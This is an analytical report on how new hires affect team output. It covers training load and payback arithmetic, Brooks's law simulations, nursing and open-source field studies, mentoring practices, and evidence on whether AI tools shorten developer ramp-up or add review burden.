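Training takes up all of the incumbents' time when the number of newcomers multiplied by their average load equals the number of incumbents. In the two-group model, that happens when (g + q)τ equals 1 divided by the average load. The load in the example averages 0.25 over the ramp-up, so the team would need four newcomers for each incumbent. With a one-year ramp-up and no departures, it would have to grow about 55-fold in a year.

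That limit is far too reassuring. In a fast-growing team most newcomers have only just arrived and need the most help, and they can't become incumbents within weeks. If everyone takes exactly T years to learn the job and the load falls in a straight line, adding up the load over everyone hired in the past T years gives the share of incumbents' time that training takes:

m0(1 + q/g)[e^(gT) − (e^(gT) − 1)/(gT)].

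With m0 = 0.5 and T = 1, this reaches 100 percent when the team grows about 4.2-fold a year with no departures, or 3.9-fold with a departure rate of 0.2. Experienced people would then spend all their time training. The documentation for Vensim, a simulation program, describes a similar extreme in which they "do nothing but make more experienced people".

Most teams would run short of mentors long before that. *Modelling the Mentee-Mentor Population Dynamics* (Schaffel, Bourque and Wesolkowski, 2021) simulates a hypothetical military occupation in which training slows once there is more than one newcomer for every three mentors. Extra newcomers then either share the available teaching or wait for a place.

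With that limit and a one-year ramp-up, g + q can't exceed one third without slowing training. A team that loses nobody could grow by about 40 percent a year. At a departure rate of 0.2, a team could grow by only about 14 percent a year, because replacing people who leave would use 60 percent of its training capacity.

Under the same rule, six incumbents could train two newcomers at full speed. If the team hires three, each gets two thirds of the usual help and takes 18 months instead of 12 to become fully productive. Output at first falls to 5, rather than the 4.5 it would fall to if all three got full help, because the incumbents spend less time teaching. But payback takes nine months instead of eight, and after 18 months the team has gained 18 person-months from the hires instead of 27. Richardson built the same trade-off into his model, in which supervision takes senior engineers away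 from their own work but shortens the time newcomers need it.

#### Doubling a workforce

A workforce can run short of mentors while it grows, even if it will have plenty afterwards. Schaffel and colleagues started with 25 newcomers and 100 mentors and hired at the constant rate that would eventually sustain 50 newcomers and 200 mentors. Both mixes are within the limit of one newcomer to three mentors, but the original 100 mentors could not train people as fast as they arrived. The backlog kept growing until there were 150 mentors.

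The shortage got worse when Schaffel and colleagues simulated people arriving, finishing training and leaving one at a time, at random. On average, these simulations had roughly 17 percent more newcomers in training than the smooth equations predicted, and the workforce took longer to reach its new size. Random variation slows training overall because losing a mentor delays newcomers when mentors are scarce, but gaining one doesn't speed up training when there are already enough.

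The difference almost disappeared when the workforce was 100 times larger. A team of six is far smaller than the original workforce, and one departure removes a sixth of its mentors. Smooth formulas such as (g + q)τ are therefore likely to underestimate how long a small team takes to grow if it is already close to its training limit.

#### When incumbents leave because of growth

The formulas also treat departures as independent of hiring. At the company Richardson studied, real revenue had grown by 30 to 35 percent a year for a decade, and a number of senior engineers left between 1977 and 1979. Their reasons for leaving varied, but tended to involve administrative work and the large and growing share of new engineers.

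In his model, each time a senior engineer leaves, newcomers get less supervision and take longer to become experienced, so fewer people are ready to replace the next senior engineer who leaves.

In the six-person example, if one incumbent resigns because of the strain on the day three newcomers start, output falls to 3.5 instead of 4.5. The newcomers then take until month 13.5, instead of month 8, to make up the lost work, even if the remaining five incumbents can train them just as quickly.

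## Does adding people lower output? Simulations and field evidence

In the best-known computer simulation of a software project, a newcomer adds about 30% of an incumbent's output from the first day, and hiring lowers a team's output only once the team has about 15 people. That threshold follows from the values the model's builders chose for newcomers' output, training time and communication. Field evidence could show whether those values are realistic, but the main tests of Brooks's law on real projects compare large teams with small ones. Such comparisons don't isolate the effect of hiring, because a large team may not have hired anyone for years.

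### How the simulation treats new hires

Tarek Abdel-Hamid built the model for his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1984 and later published it in a book with Stuart Madnick. The model is based on interviews with software managers at five organizations and on earlier research. *The Use of Statistical Measures to Validate System Dynamics Models* (Stephan, 1992) says the model suits projects of 10,000 to 250,000 lines of code that an organization carries out in a familiar setting.

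The model divides staff into newly hired and experienced people. At each step it calculates how many people the project needs to finish on time, hires towards that number, moves some newcomers into the experienced group and works out how much the team gets done. Han (1997), in *Using System Dynamics in Business Simulation Training Games*, translated the model into newer software and printed its equations, which contain these values:

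| Quantity | Value in the model |
|---|---|
| Average time to hire someone | 40 working days |
| Average time for a newcomer to become experienced | 80 working days |
| Newcomer's relative output | 0.5 |
| Training load | 0.2 |
| Most newcomers allowed per experienced person | 3 |
| Newcomers' errors per task | Twice those of experienced staff |
| Working time lost to communication | 1.5% in a team of 5, 6% in a team of 10, 24% in a team of 20 |

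A newcomer's net contribution is therefore 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 until he or she becomes experienced, when it jumps to 1. On average, one newcomer in 80 becomes experienced each day, so 37 percent of a group hired together are still newcomers after 80 days. Lahteenmaa-Swerdlyk and colleagues called this single-stage learning unrealistic.

The jump itself is also unrealistic. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development*, which describes a later version of the model, replaces it with a curve on which productivity rises 25 percent each time a team's average experience doubles. Newcomers start with 0.2 years of experience. On this curve, they produce about 52 percent as much as someone at the reference level of 1.5 years, which is almost exactly the starting value in the original model. But they need another 1.3 years of work to close the gap, instead of an average of 80 days.

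The training load of 0.2 is reasonable as an average. The curve fitted to American employers' reports starts at 0.47 and averages about 0.15 over the first 16 weeks (80 working days). But a constant load understates training in the first few weeks, when it takes up nearly half of an incumbent's time. Those employers rated new hires' initial productivity at about 49 out of 100, so a newcomer's net contribution in the first week would be close to zero instead of 0.3.

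The model also assumes that in normal conditions people spend 60 percent of the working day on the project and the rest on breaks, conversation and other business. When the project falls behind, they raise that share for up to 50 working days, until they are exhausted. If real teams do the same, existing staff may make up some of the training time by working harder, and their output records would understate how much extra work a new hire creates for them.

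### When late hiring costs more, and when it also causes delay

Late hiring always makes the simulated project more expensive. The project pays for a full day of a newcomer's time but gets only 0.3 of a day's work. Over an average learning period of 80 days, it loses 56 person-days per hire, or less if the project ends sooner. Any model that assumes newcomers draw full pay and contribute less than incumbents will produce the same result.

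Adding people delays a project only if it reduces the total amount of work done between their arrival and the deadline. Neimeier (1994), in *Dynamics Software Life cycle Model*, attributes such delays to the burden of training. With the values above, however, training alone cannot cause a delay, because a newcomer produces more than twice the output lost to training.

Adding people can lower output by increasing the time everyone spends on communication. In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model, the percentage of time each person loses to communication is 0.06 times the square of the team's size. McGill University's student exercise uses the same rule without the 0.06, so the loss is about 17 times as large. With Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's figures, three newcomers who join six incumbents raise output by about 12 percent at once. In a team of 15 or more, one newcomer lowers output, because the rest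 of the team loses more to the extra communication than the newcomer adds.

If a team of 20 experienced people hires one more, everyone's communication loss rises from 24 to 26.7 percent, and the team's output initially falls by about 0.3 of one person's uninterrupted work. Output returns to its old level after an average of 78 working days, and the team has made up the lost work after about 194, or nearly ten months. The hire delays a project that is due before then and speeds up one that is due later, but the faster project still costs more.

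Lin, Abdel-Hamid and Sherif (1992), in *Software-Engineering Process Simulation Model (SEPS)*, describe a related model, built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, with a different formula for communication. For a team of S people, it multiplies output by

1.03 × e^(−0.02S).

If a newcomer again has a net contribution of 0.3, hiring starts to lower output at the same team size, about 15. This match is only weak confirmation, since Abdel-Hamid worked on both models. The models also differ on when even a fully trained extra person stops adding to output, which happens at about 24 people in the older model and 50 in the newer one.

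Newcomers' mistakes reduce the gain in small teams as well. At the start of a project, experienced people in the older model make 1.5 errors per 60-line task, and each error takes 0.6 days to repair. If the team finds and repairs every error as it goes, the first newcomer to join six incumbents adds about 0.14 of an incumbent's output, before any loss to communication. Near the end of coding, errors are half as common and take half as long to repair, and the newcomer adds a little over 0.2. Both contributions are positive, but a slightly slower start or a slightly heavier training load would make them negative.

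The effect of adding people also depends on the order of the tasks. Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) also simulated late hiring in *Brooks' Law Revisited* and found that it always raised the cost, but delayed the project only under certain constraints on the sequence of tasks. If five tasks must be done one after another, a second person has little to do, however quickly they learn.

#### A smaller simulated team

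Most of these models describe medium-sized or large projects, but *Sociology in Software Engineering* (Caulfield, Kohli and Maj, 2004) simulated a team of eight. In the simulation, new hires worked at 50 percent of capacity for two months and at 75 percent for the next four, then reached 95 percent. Only some pairs of colleagues needed to coordinate, and each of those pairs spent an hour a week doing so.

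The project should have taken 12 months but was heading for just over 24. In the eighth month, the manager decided to hire four more people, who arrived about two months later and brought the finish forward only slightly. Doubling the team instead brought it forward by one further month. Caulfield and colleagues concluded that adding people late may not delay a project but helps very little.

Their listed assumptions do not fully explain such a small gain. From month ten, eight people had about 14 months of work left. Twelve trained people would need a little over nine months to finish it, or between ten and eleven if each of the original eight also had to coordinate with all four newcomers. Learning time would explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The model also leaves out the time incumbents spend on training, so it could not have shown output falling because of that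 training.

### Checks against two NASA projects

Abdel-Hamid and Madnick tested their model on the software projects for two NASA satellites, DE-A and DE-B. NASA was not among the five organizations whose managers they had interviewed. Stephan later measured how much the simulated figures differed from the real ones throughout each project.

| Typical error of the simulation | DE-A | DE-B |
|---|---|---|
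| Managers' estimate of the total schedule | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Person-days spent so far | 9.3% | 2.8% |
| Number of staff wanted | 17.6% | 11.0% |

Stephan considered an error of up to 10 percent acceptable. The model's errors in schedule and cost were within that limit, but its errors in staff numbers were larger, although on DE-A the error was only about one person. He accepted the larger errors because the simulated workforce rose and fell at about the same times as the real one, and the model's purpose is to explain how projects behave.

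The match is good, but nobody compared the values that matter most here, the simulated training time and newcomers' output, with what happened at NASA. A model that underestimates training and overestimates rework, for example, could still produce the right total cost.

DE-A is also a real case of late hiring. Abdel-Hamid (1990) reports in *On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* that DE-A's managers kept to the original schedule for most of the design and coding, even as the job grew. They added staff instead, many of them late in the project, because NASA required finished software 90 days before the satellite's launch. The project took 380 working days instead of 320, and about 2,200 person-days of work instead of 1,100.

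Those figures are consistent with Brooks's law, but the finished system also had 24,400 lines of code instead of the planned 16,000, so the project would have run over even if every new hire had been fully productive on arrival. Researchers use simulation because NASA could not run the project again without the late hires.

### How much staffing can add to cost and time

In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (1989), Abdel-Hamid also used the model to vary how often people leave, how quickly the project replaces them and how quickly the replacements learn. At worst, these rates added 40 to 60 percent to a simulated project's cost and duration.

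This is an upper limit for the cases he simulated, and it combines three problems. A project that waits months for a replacement loses work because a post is empty, even if the replacement needs no training. The result is a good reason to include staffing in a project's estimates, but it does not measure what newcomers cost, because it depends on the same assumed output and training time as the rest of the model.

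### How well managers allow for learning time

Even if new hires eventually raise output, managers may hire them too late. Bosley (1994), in *An Experimental Investigation of Time Delays in Software Project Staffing*, tested this with about 50 graduate students at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Each student managed the same simulated project, based on a real NASA project. Every 40 working days they read a progress report and chose a staffing level. Their goal was to finish on time at the lowest cost, and they expected the result to count towards their course grade.

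Bosley divided the students at random into four groups. New staff took an average of either 12 or 60 working days to arrive, and then either 9 or 80 to learn the job. Bosley told each group its delays in written instructions, and also told the groups with slow learning that newcomers would be half as productive as experienced staff and would take up a quarter of a colleague's time.

The students who faced only the long learning time hired early, at days 40 and 80, then kept the team roughly the same size. They hired again near the end, when they saw they would miss their targets, but those new people had little time left to become useful.

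*Coping with staffing delays in software project management* (Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Bosley, 1999) reports that managers in such an experiment did badly when hiring was slow and worse when new hires were slow to learn. Managers who faced both delays did considerably worse than those who faced only one.

One possible reason is that a vacancy is easier to notice than a colleague who is only partly productive. A manager who asked for six people and has four knows that two are missing. Once all six have arrived, the team looks complete, even if two of them are still learning. The progress reports showed what share of the staff was experienced, but the students had to work out for themselves how that affected output.

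Part of the difference may come from the length of the delay, because slow learning added 71 days in Bosley's design and slow hiring added only 48. Slow learning also makes a project more expensive even when the manager makes every decision correctly. The students had studied software management but were not working project managers.

Experienced staff can make the same mistake. Han describes a training game in which General Electric employees tried to rescue a project by adding people. The new people took longer to learn the job than the players expected and created communication problems. A General Electric project manager remarked that when this happens in real life, managers decide they added the wrong people. A manager who concludes this may replace newcomers just as they are about to become useful, and start the learning period again.

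### Team size on real projects

Researchers have tested Brooks's law outside simulations using data from open-source software projects, which keep a public record of every change, and have reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than the number of active developers. In a typical project, output was proportional to that number raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers produced about two and a half times as much. By contrast, *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016), which covered 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total, found that output per developer fell as teams grew. It fell more in projects where developers increasingly had to edit the same files.

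Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Sornette and his co-authors counted the people active within a period of a few days and the changes they made. Scholtes and his co-authors counted team members over a much longer period and measured how much text each change altered. A count over a few days misses a developer who spends that time answering questions and submits nothing, which makes the rest of the team look more productive. More work can also bring in more people, since a busy week before a release both attracts contributors and produces many changes.

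Commercial projects show yet another pattern. QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, found that large teams did not take notably longer than average. They finished small projects in average time or less, but this advantage had disappeared by 100,000 lines of code. Large teams also produced more defects, and their projects cost three times the average at 50,000 lines and almost eight times at one million. Managers may add people to projects that are already in trouble, so the extra staff may not have caused all of the extra cost.

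None of these comparisons can show whether output falls after a hire, because team size is a poor indicator of how recently people joined. It is a better guide to the lasting burden of coordination than to the temporary burden of newcomers. Twenty developers who have worked together for five years have nobody to train. A team of five that has just hired two of its members may be spending a fifth of its time on training, but it would still be classed as a small, efficient team in a study of team size.

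*How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* works out how much time a software project must have left after training for a late hire to be worthwhile, but reports finding no figures for how much effort the training takes.

### What happens when people join and leave

Hospitals keep better records of who is on a team and when. *Human Capital and Productivity in a Team Environment* (Bartel, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2014) followed nursing units in the US veterans' hospital system month by month and measured their performance by the length of patients' stays. Stays were about 1.3 percent shorter for each additional year of nurses' average tenure on the unit.

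Performance also fell when a unit took in new hires, lost experienced nurses or used temporary staff, and by more than the change in the nurses' average experience could explain. Of the findings in these studies, this is the closest to Brooks's argument. Average experience would account for newcomers' slower work, so the rest of the loss suggests that their arrival also makes the people around them less effective, whether through training or disrupted routines.

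The nursing study does not show how long one newcomer's effect lasts. Another limitation is that hospital units often hire because somebody has left, and a resignation may itself be a sign of trouble on the unit. Following the same units over time accounts for permanent differences between them, but not for a bad month that both leads a nurse to quit and lengthens patients' stays.

Rapid growth can do much more damage than a single new hire. Han cites a real case, the American airline People Express, which expanded fast and trained intensively, and kept hiring while earlier recruits were still learning. She attributes its bankruptcy to too many inexperienced employees and training that took up too much time. Airlines can fail for many reasons, so one bankruptcy is weak evidence for any single cause.

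### How much of this applies to a small research team

In Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model, communication makes hiring harmful only in groups much larger than six. If a research group of six produces less after a hire, the likely reason is that newcomers in research start less productive, or need more help, than newcomers in the model. Both are plausible, because a new researcher may have no early work comparable to the small bugs a new programmer can fix in the first week.

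The model's answer depends heavily on the starting values. Suppose a newcomer initially produces nothing and takes up half of an incumbent's time, as in the worked example of payback, but takes the model's average of 80 working days to learn. If we ignore communication, the group's output falls at once and returns to its earlier level after 32 working days. After 70, the group has made up the lost output. If learning takes an average of 240 working days, or about a year, those times become 97 and 210 days.

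The field evidence partly supports this. Emanuel and colleagues showed that teaching lowers senior engineers' output, and the nursing study found a loss when units took on new people. Neither measured how long a research team's total output stays down after a hire. Nursing units also differ from research groups. Much nursing work follows standard procedures, which should help newcomers contribute sooner and could make the loss smaller. But a mistake on a ward affects patients immediately and colleagues have to fix it the same day, which could make the loss larger.

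A small team is unlikely to be able to tell from its own records whether adding a person lowered its output. In a team of six, losing half a person's work lowers output by about 8 percent. If the team's monthly output typically varies by 20 percent for unrelated reasons, distinguishing a fall of that size from chance would take almost four years of monthly figures from before the hire and as many from after it, by which time the newcomer would long since have finished learning.

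## What shortens ramp-up or spares incumbents' time

Newcomers with a mentor contribute more in their first months than those without one, and newcomers who use AI tools every day submit their first ten changes in about half the time. The researchers did not record how much time colleagues spent helping, so neither finding shows that hiring takes less of a team's time. AI tools now answer many questions that newcomers used to ask colleagues, but they also give experienced colleagues more code to review.

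### What a team can change

A team can help newcomers learn faster, reduce the help each of them needs, or have someone else give it. The worked example of payback shows how much each change is worth. In that example, a newcomer starts with no output, takes up half an incumbent's time and needs 12 months to reach full productivity.

| Change to the example | Break-even point (months) | Payback time (months) | Largest accumulated loss (person-months) | Net gain after a year (person-months) |
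|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ramp-up time halved | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Starting training load halved | 2.4 | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Half of the help comes from a colleague who is half as productive | 3.3 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

Halving the ramp-up time gains the most over a year, because the new hire then spends six months of it at full output. A team with a deadline in the next three months gains more from halving the training load on colleagues.

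Some measures shorten ramp-up only by increasing the load on incumbents. New engineers at Google took longer to ramp up when they started remotely, but Emanuel and colleagues found that sitting together lowers senior engineers' output. Extra mentoring involves the same trade-off. If a team raises the starting load in the example from 0.5 to 0.75, ramp-up must fall from 12 months to about nine to avoid delaying payback.

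### Mentoring

In 2013, Facebook ran a programme in which experienced open-source developers mentored about 120 university students on nine projects. *The Role of Mentoring and Project Characteristics for Onboarding* (Fagerholm, Guinea and colleagues, 2014) compared students on four of these with people who had joined the same projects on their own. The students spent three days at Facebook's offices, where mentors taught them the code and the tools. Afterwards they worked in teams from their universities, while the mentors suggested small tasks, reviewed their code and answered questions.

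Over 16 weeks, the students made 98 commits (saved changes to a project's code), while the comparison group made 42. The paper describes the students' contribution as about three times as large, but these counts give a ratio of 2.3.

The ratio was between 2.2 and 2.4 in every project, although the students' totals ranged from 11 commits in the youngest project to 40 in the oldest. Fagerholm and colleagues suggest that mentoring may have a greater effect in mature projects. But on these figures, mentored and unmentored newcomers both did more in mature projects, and the mentored ones' proportional advantage was about the same in every project.

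The groups differed in more than mentoring. The universities selected the students, who worked in teams and in some cases earned course credit. Many people in the comparison group were probably volunteers, who may have wanted to fix one bug and leave. However, the timing favoured the comparison group, because the researchers counted the students' work from the start of the programme but everyone else's from a week before their first commit. If a volunteer struggled for two months before that commit, all but the last week was left out.

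Fagerholm and colleagues did not measure how much of their own work the mentors lost. They observed that mentoring took considerable time and effort, and they recommended limiting how long it lasts and offering mentors something in return, such as help with neglected tasks. During the programme, projects could easily have lost more work from mentors than they gained from students. The students made 56 more commits than the comparison group, which is 14 per project, or slightly less than one a week. If mentoring reduced experienced developers' output by one commit a week on each project, the project lost more commits than it gained over those 16 weeks.

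### Who should do the teaching

Most advice on mentoring favours giving each newcomer one designated person to ask. In *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, 18 Microsoft developers had a mentor or "onboarding buddy", and 14 of them found that person helpful. Newcomers often hesitate to bother busy colleagues, and they found it easier to ask questions that might sound stupid when it was someone's job to answer them.

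A designated mentor may also reduce the total time the team spends helping. At IBM, asking the wrong colleague could waste an hour of both people's time, and a mentor can send the newcomer to the right one. But the main effect is to shift interruptions from everyone else to the mentor. One of the Microsoft developers instead had an online channel where any experienced colleague could reply, and he got answers quickly. Such a channel spreads the work, but each question may interrupt several people.

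Teams can also spare senior colleagues' time by letting recent hires teach newer ones. Some developers in Microsoft's earlier survey said that recent hires had helped them most. The team also loses less output when a recent hire spends an hour helping than when a senior colleague does. If a recent hire who is half as productive as an incumbent gives half of the help, payback in the example comes after 6.5 months instead of eight.

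That saving disappears if the recent hire takes twice as long over each answer. Even then, the senior colleague gets back a quarter of the working week at the start, which may be worth it if nobody else can do the hardest work. A recent hire may also pass on a mistake that a senior colleague has to find later. The evidence for the practice is thin because it comes from survey comments, not records of output.

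### Which tasks newcomers should start with

*A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* draws on interviews with 32 developers who had recently changed teams and 15 managers, followed by surveys of more people in both groups. It found that managers assign early tasks in three main ways.

The most common approach is to start new hires on simple tasks and make them gradually harder. One manager gave newcomers simple bugs and configuration settings in the first week, then small bugs and features for two or three weeks. After that, they spent three to nine months becoming expert in one part of the product. In the survey, 86 percent of managers said they started junior developers this way, but only 49 percent said they did so with senior ones.

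Teams under pressure more often give newcomers whatever is next in the queue. This work is useful at once, but it may be far too hard for them. Eight of the 12 developers who started this way described their tasks as challenging, and one said she had no confidence at all when she took on an urgent one. The two managers who used this approach both had newcomers work alongside an experienced developer at first, so the early output came with a heavier training load for the team.

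Managers can also assign a loosely defined task, such as building a prototype of a new tool. Over a quarter of the surveyed managers did this with senior hires, compared with about one in 20 with junior hires. Mistakes in a prototype outside the main product do little damage, but progress can be slow. Two of the six developers who started this way had not yet delivered their task when the researchers interviewed them, and one of the two felt under pressure because colleagues were delivering more often.

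Nobody measured what these newcomers produced, so the study can't show which approach shortens ramp-up most. Simple tasks probably require the least help, provided the team has enough of them and someone has time to pick them out.

#### A trivial first change

One Microsoft organization of about 4,000 developers deliberately gave new hires a trivial first pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review before merging it. Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) report in *EngThrive* that time to the first pull request fell by 30 percent, and that participants made 23 percent more pull requests over their first twelve months than a control group.

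The second result is surprisingly large. The trivial change adds only one pull request to the total, and starting a week or two earlier adds only 2 to 4 percent to a year's working time, so most of the difference must have come from a lasting effect. Interviews suggest that the exercise made participants set up their tools and learn the team's procedures and vocabulary, all of which would help with later work.

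Differences between the two groups could also explain it. Houck and colleagues do not describe how the organization chose participants. If it chose them at random, the comparison is good evidence that the exercise worked. If enthusiastic managers volunteered their teams, those managers may also have given clearer tasks and more help. The paper also gives no group sizes or margin of error. Because the organization was openly trying to improve a pull-request measure, its managers may have gone on encouraging small, frequent changes, which raise the count without increasing the work done.

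Houck and colleagues also report that, by a new hire's tenth pull request, they have a better than even chance of predicting that person's output pattern over the next two years. Hurrying people to their tenth pull request would not necessarily make them more productive later, since those who get there quickly may already be faster workers.

The exercise is still worth copying. A reviewer needs only a few minutes to approve a corrected typo, and the team finds out in the first week if the newcomer's tools don't work.

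### Documents and setup tools

Good documentation lets newcomers answer some questions themselves. Of the developers surveyed for *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, 90 percent agreed that clear, current documentation helps new members learn. A small team has less reason to write it than a large one. If a guide takes 20 hours to write and saves colleagues five hours per newcomer, the team recovers the writing time with the fourth hire. A team that hires one person a year would need four years to do so, and by then much of the guide would be out of date.

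Researchers have also built software to guide newcomers, mostly systems that recommend a first task, a mentor or some code to read. *Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* reviewed 32 studies of such tools and found that researchers most often tested them in laboratory experiments. Those experiments can show that a tool finds a suitable bug for a newcomer to fix, but not that a team gets more done over the following months.

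Microsoft has used an AI tool called FirstMate with new hires to set up their working environment, find relevant documents and introduce them to the code. Houck and colleagues report that it cut the time to a first pull request by 65 percent without making that first task easier.

In the payback example, a two-month wait for working tools delays payback from eight months to 10.3. If a tool cut that wait by 65 percent, to about three weeks, and the newcomer still became fully productive after 12 months, payback would come after about 8.9 months. The gain is much smaller for a team whose newcomers already get working tools within a few days.

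Houck and colleagues do not report whether FirstMate's users produced more over the year. That would be useful to know, because they credit the benefits of the trivial pull request partly to newcomers setting up their own tools, and FirstMate does that setup for them.

### AI use and the tenth pull request

DX, which sells software for measuring developers' work, has the longest data series on AI and ramp-up. It measures ramp-up as the number of days until a new hire's tenth merged pull request. *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* (DX, 2025) covers six multinational companies. *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (Reock, 2026) gives later figures for developers who use AI daily, from a random sample of 400 companies.

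| New hires | Sample | Days to tenth pull request |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use | Six multinationals | 91 |
| Monthly use | Six multinationals | 84 |
| Weekly use | Six multinationals | 73.5 |
| Daily use | Six multinationals | 49 |
| Daily use | 400 companies, earlier figure | 39 |
| Daily use | 400 companies, later figure | 33 |

The 49-day and 39-day figures come from different companies, so the change between them is not a trend. The fall from 39 to 33 days is a better comparison, although DX gives two dates for the 39-day figure. Reock's article places it in the fourth quarter of 2025, and a later DX report places it in the third.

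The gap between 91 and 49 days may have little to do with learning, because newcomers who make more pull requests will reach ten sooner even if they learn no faster. After this early period, daily users of AI in the six companies merged 1.3 pull requests a week, and non-users merged 0.65. At those rates, ten would take a daily user about 54 days and a non-user about 108. Both groups reached their tenth a little sooner than that, so neither had a slow start by this measure. The whole gap could arise because daily users make about twice as many pull requests at every stage.

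New hires also chose how much to use AI. Someone who writes code all day has more reason to use a coding tool than someone who spends their first months in meetings and design work, and would reach ten pull requests sooner even without the tool.

Reock says new hires' time to a tenth pull request has more than halved since early 2024, but DX found that developers in general merged only 10 to 15 percent more pull requests in February 2026 than in November 2024. Either AI has helped new hires far more than their colleagues, or much of the drop in time comes from comparing different groups of people.

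Better comparisons are becoming harder to make. In *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, Reock writes that over 90 percent of developers now use AI, which leaves DX without a control group. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, had a similar problem when it paid experienced developers to do some tasks with AI and others without. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

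DX's results are also not fully independent of Microsoft's. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) lists Brian Houck, the first author of *EngThrive*, among its research staff. Reock cautions that the tenth pull request is a narrow measure because it leaves out the quality of the changes, the rework they cause and how well new hires understand the systems they are changing.

### What happened in call centres

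The best evidence that AI shortens ramp-up comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, comparing those who had it with those still waiting for it. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly.

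Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't, so newcomers reached that level in about a third of the time. The number of issues resolved is also a better measure of useful output than the number of pull requests.

The assistant may also have saved senior staff some time. Brynjolfsson reports in his summary of the study that customers asked to speak to a manager less often, and every such request takes up a manager's time. This doesn't show that newcomers asked for less help.

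A later field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), had more mixed results. AI shortened customer-service chats and raised customers' ratings, but did not reduce how often customers had to try again. It also seemed to disrupt how the best agents worked.

Support agents handle many similar problems, so an AI assistant can pass on what good agents have said before. In a software or research team, the reasons for past decisions often aren't written down, so an AI tool can provide only a guess and the newcomer still has to ask a colleague.

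### Fewer questions but more review

New developers seem to ask their colleagues fewer questions now that they can ask AI. One junior developer interviewed for *From Junior to Senior* (2026) reported having to ask less often because of AI agents. Another takes simple questions to AI, such as what a function does. A third had a mentor who finished by saying that any further questions could go to GPT. Questions like these are common in the first weeks, when the training load is heaviest, so AI could save colleagues substantial time, though nobody in these interviews measured it.

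Meanwhile, experienced developers have more code to check. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft-owned open-source projects after the AI coding tool GitHub Copilot came out in 2021. The study compared developers working in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with developers working in other languages. The least active contributors made 43.5 percent more commits. Core developers, who do most of the work on a project, reviewed 6.5 percent more pull requests and made 19 percent fewer commits of their own.

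The extra reviewing probably doesn't explain the whole drop. It could only if core developers spent about three times as long reviewing code as writing it, or if each review also became slower. The projects needed 2.4 percent more revisions per pull request, which suggests that reviews became somewhat harder. Copilot in 2021 was a much weaker tool than the agents of 2026, which can write an entire change.

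The study also shows why measuring newcomers against incumbents can mislead. When contributors at the edge of a project produce more and its core developers produce less, newcomers appear to catch up faster, but part of that apparent progress comes from the drop in core developers' output.

The most recent large study suggests that the burden of review has grown. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers who did a lot of reviewing, then surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. The median developer spent six to ten hours a week on review. Developers said AI had brought more and larger pull requests, some from authors who took too little responsibility for them. Most also said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

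Reock reports that pull requests nearly doubled in size in the year to mid-2026 and that developers became less satisfied with how quickly reviews came back. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey found that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. One developer interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) estimated that reviewing an AI-written change takes three to four times as long as generating it. The total review time could still be small, because generating the change may take only minutes.

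None of these studies separates newcomers' code from everyone else's, so they can't show whether AI lowers the training load. Under plausible assumptions, the load could either fall or rise. American employers reported about seven hours of help a week per newcomer in 1992. Suppose five of those hours go to answering questions and two to checking work. If AI halves the questions and doubles the amount of work to check, the total falls to 6.5 hours. If each piece of work also takes 50% longer to check, the total rises to 8.5 hours.

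New hires stop asking where things are after a few weeks, but someone has to review their code until it is as reliable as an incumbent's, which can take longer.

#### Moving the checking to newcomers

In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not. They rated other measures as more helpful, including making authors do more of the checking before requesting a review. For example, a team can require authors to first run an AI review and fix what it finds.

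This suits newcomers particularly well, because an hour of their time costs the team less than an hour of a senior reviewer's. Newcomers can fix obvious faults themselves and leave the reviewer to consider the design. It works less well for mistakes that neither the newcomer nor the AI tool can recognize, which most need an experienced colleague's attention.

Developers in the survey also valued writing down knowledge that colleagues carry in their heads, so that AI tools can use it. For a small team, a guide that was not worth writing for one newcomer a year may become worthwhile if everyone's AI tools use it every day.

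### Whether newcomers still learn

A newcomer can finish a task with AI and understand very little of it. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) cites a randomized study in which developers who learned an unfamiliar programming library with AI assistance scored lower on later tests of comprehension and debugging than those who learned it without. If the same happens at work, AI could help newcomers submit their first pull requests sooner but delay the point at which they can do the hardest work alone.

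Senior developers can use the same tools with less risk. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) points out that they already have the skills a junior developer is still trying to build while using AI.

Newcomers may also learn less from their colleagues. Half of the developers who answered Newman and colleagues' question said code review had become less valuable for learning new ways to write code, while 28 percent disagreed. *At What Cost?* (2026) warns that developers who take their problems to AI have fewer of the conversations through which juniors learn. A team could save an hour of a mentor's time now but need several more later, when the newcomer makes a mistake the missed conversation would have prevented. This is still mostly a worry, because none of the researchers followed newcomers long enough to see whether it happens.

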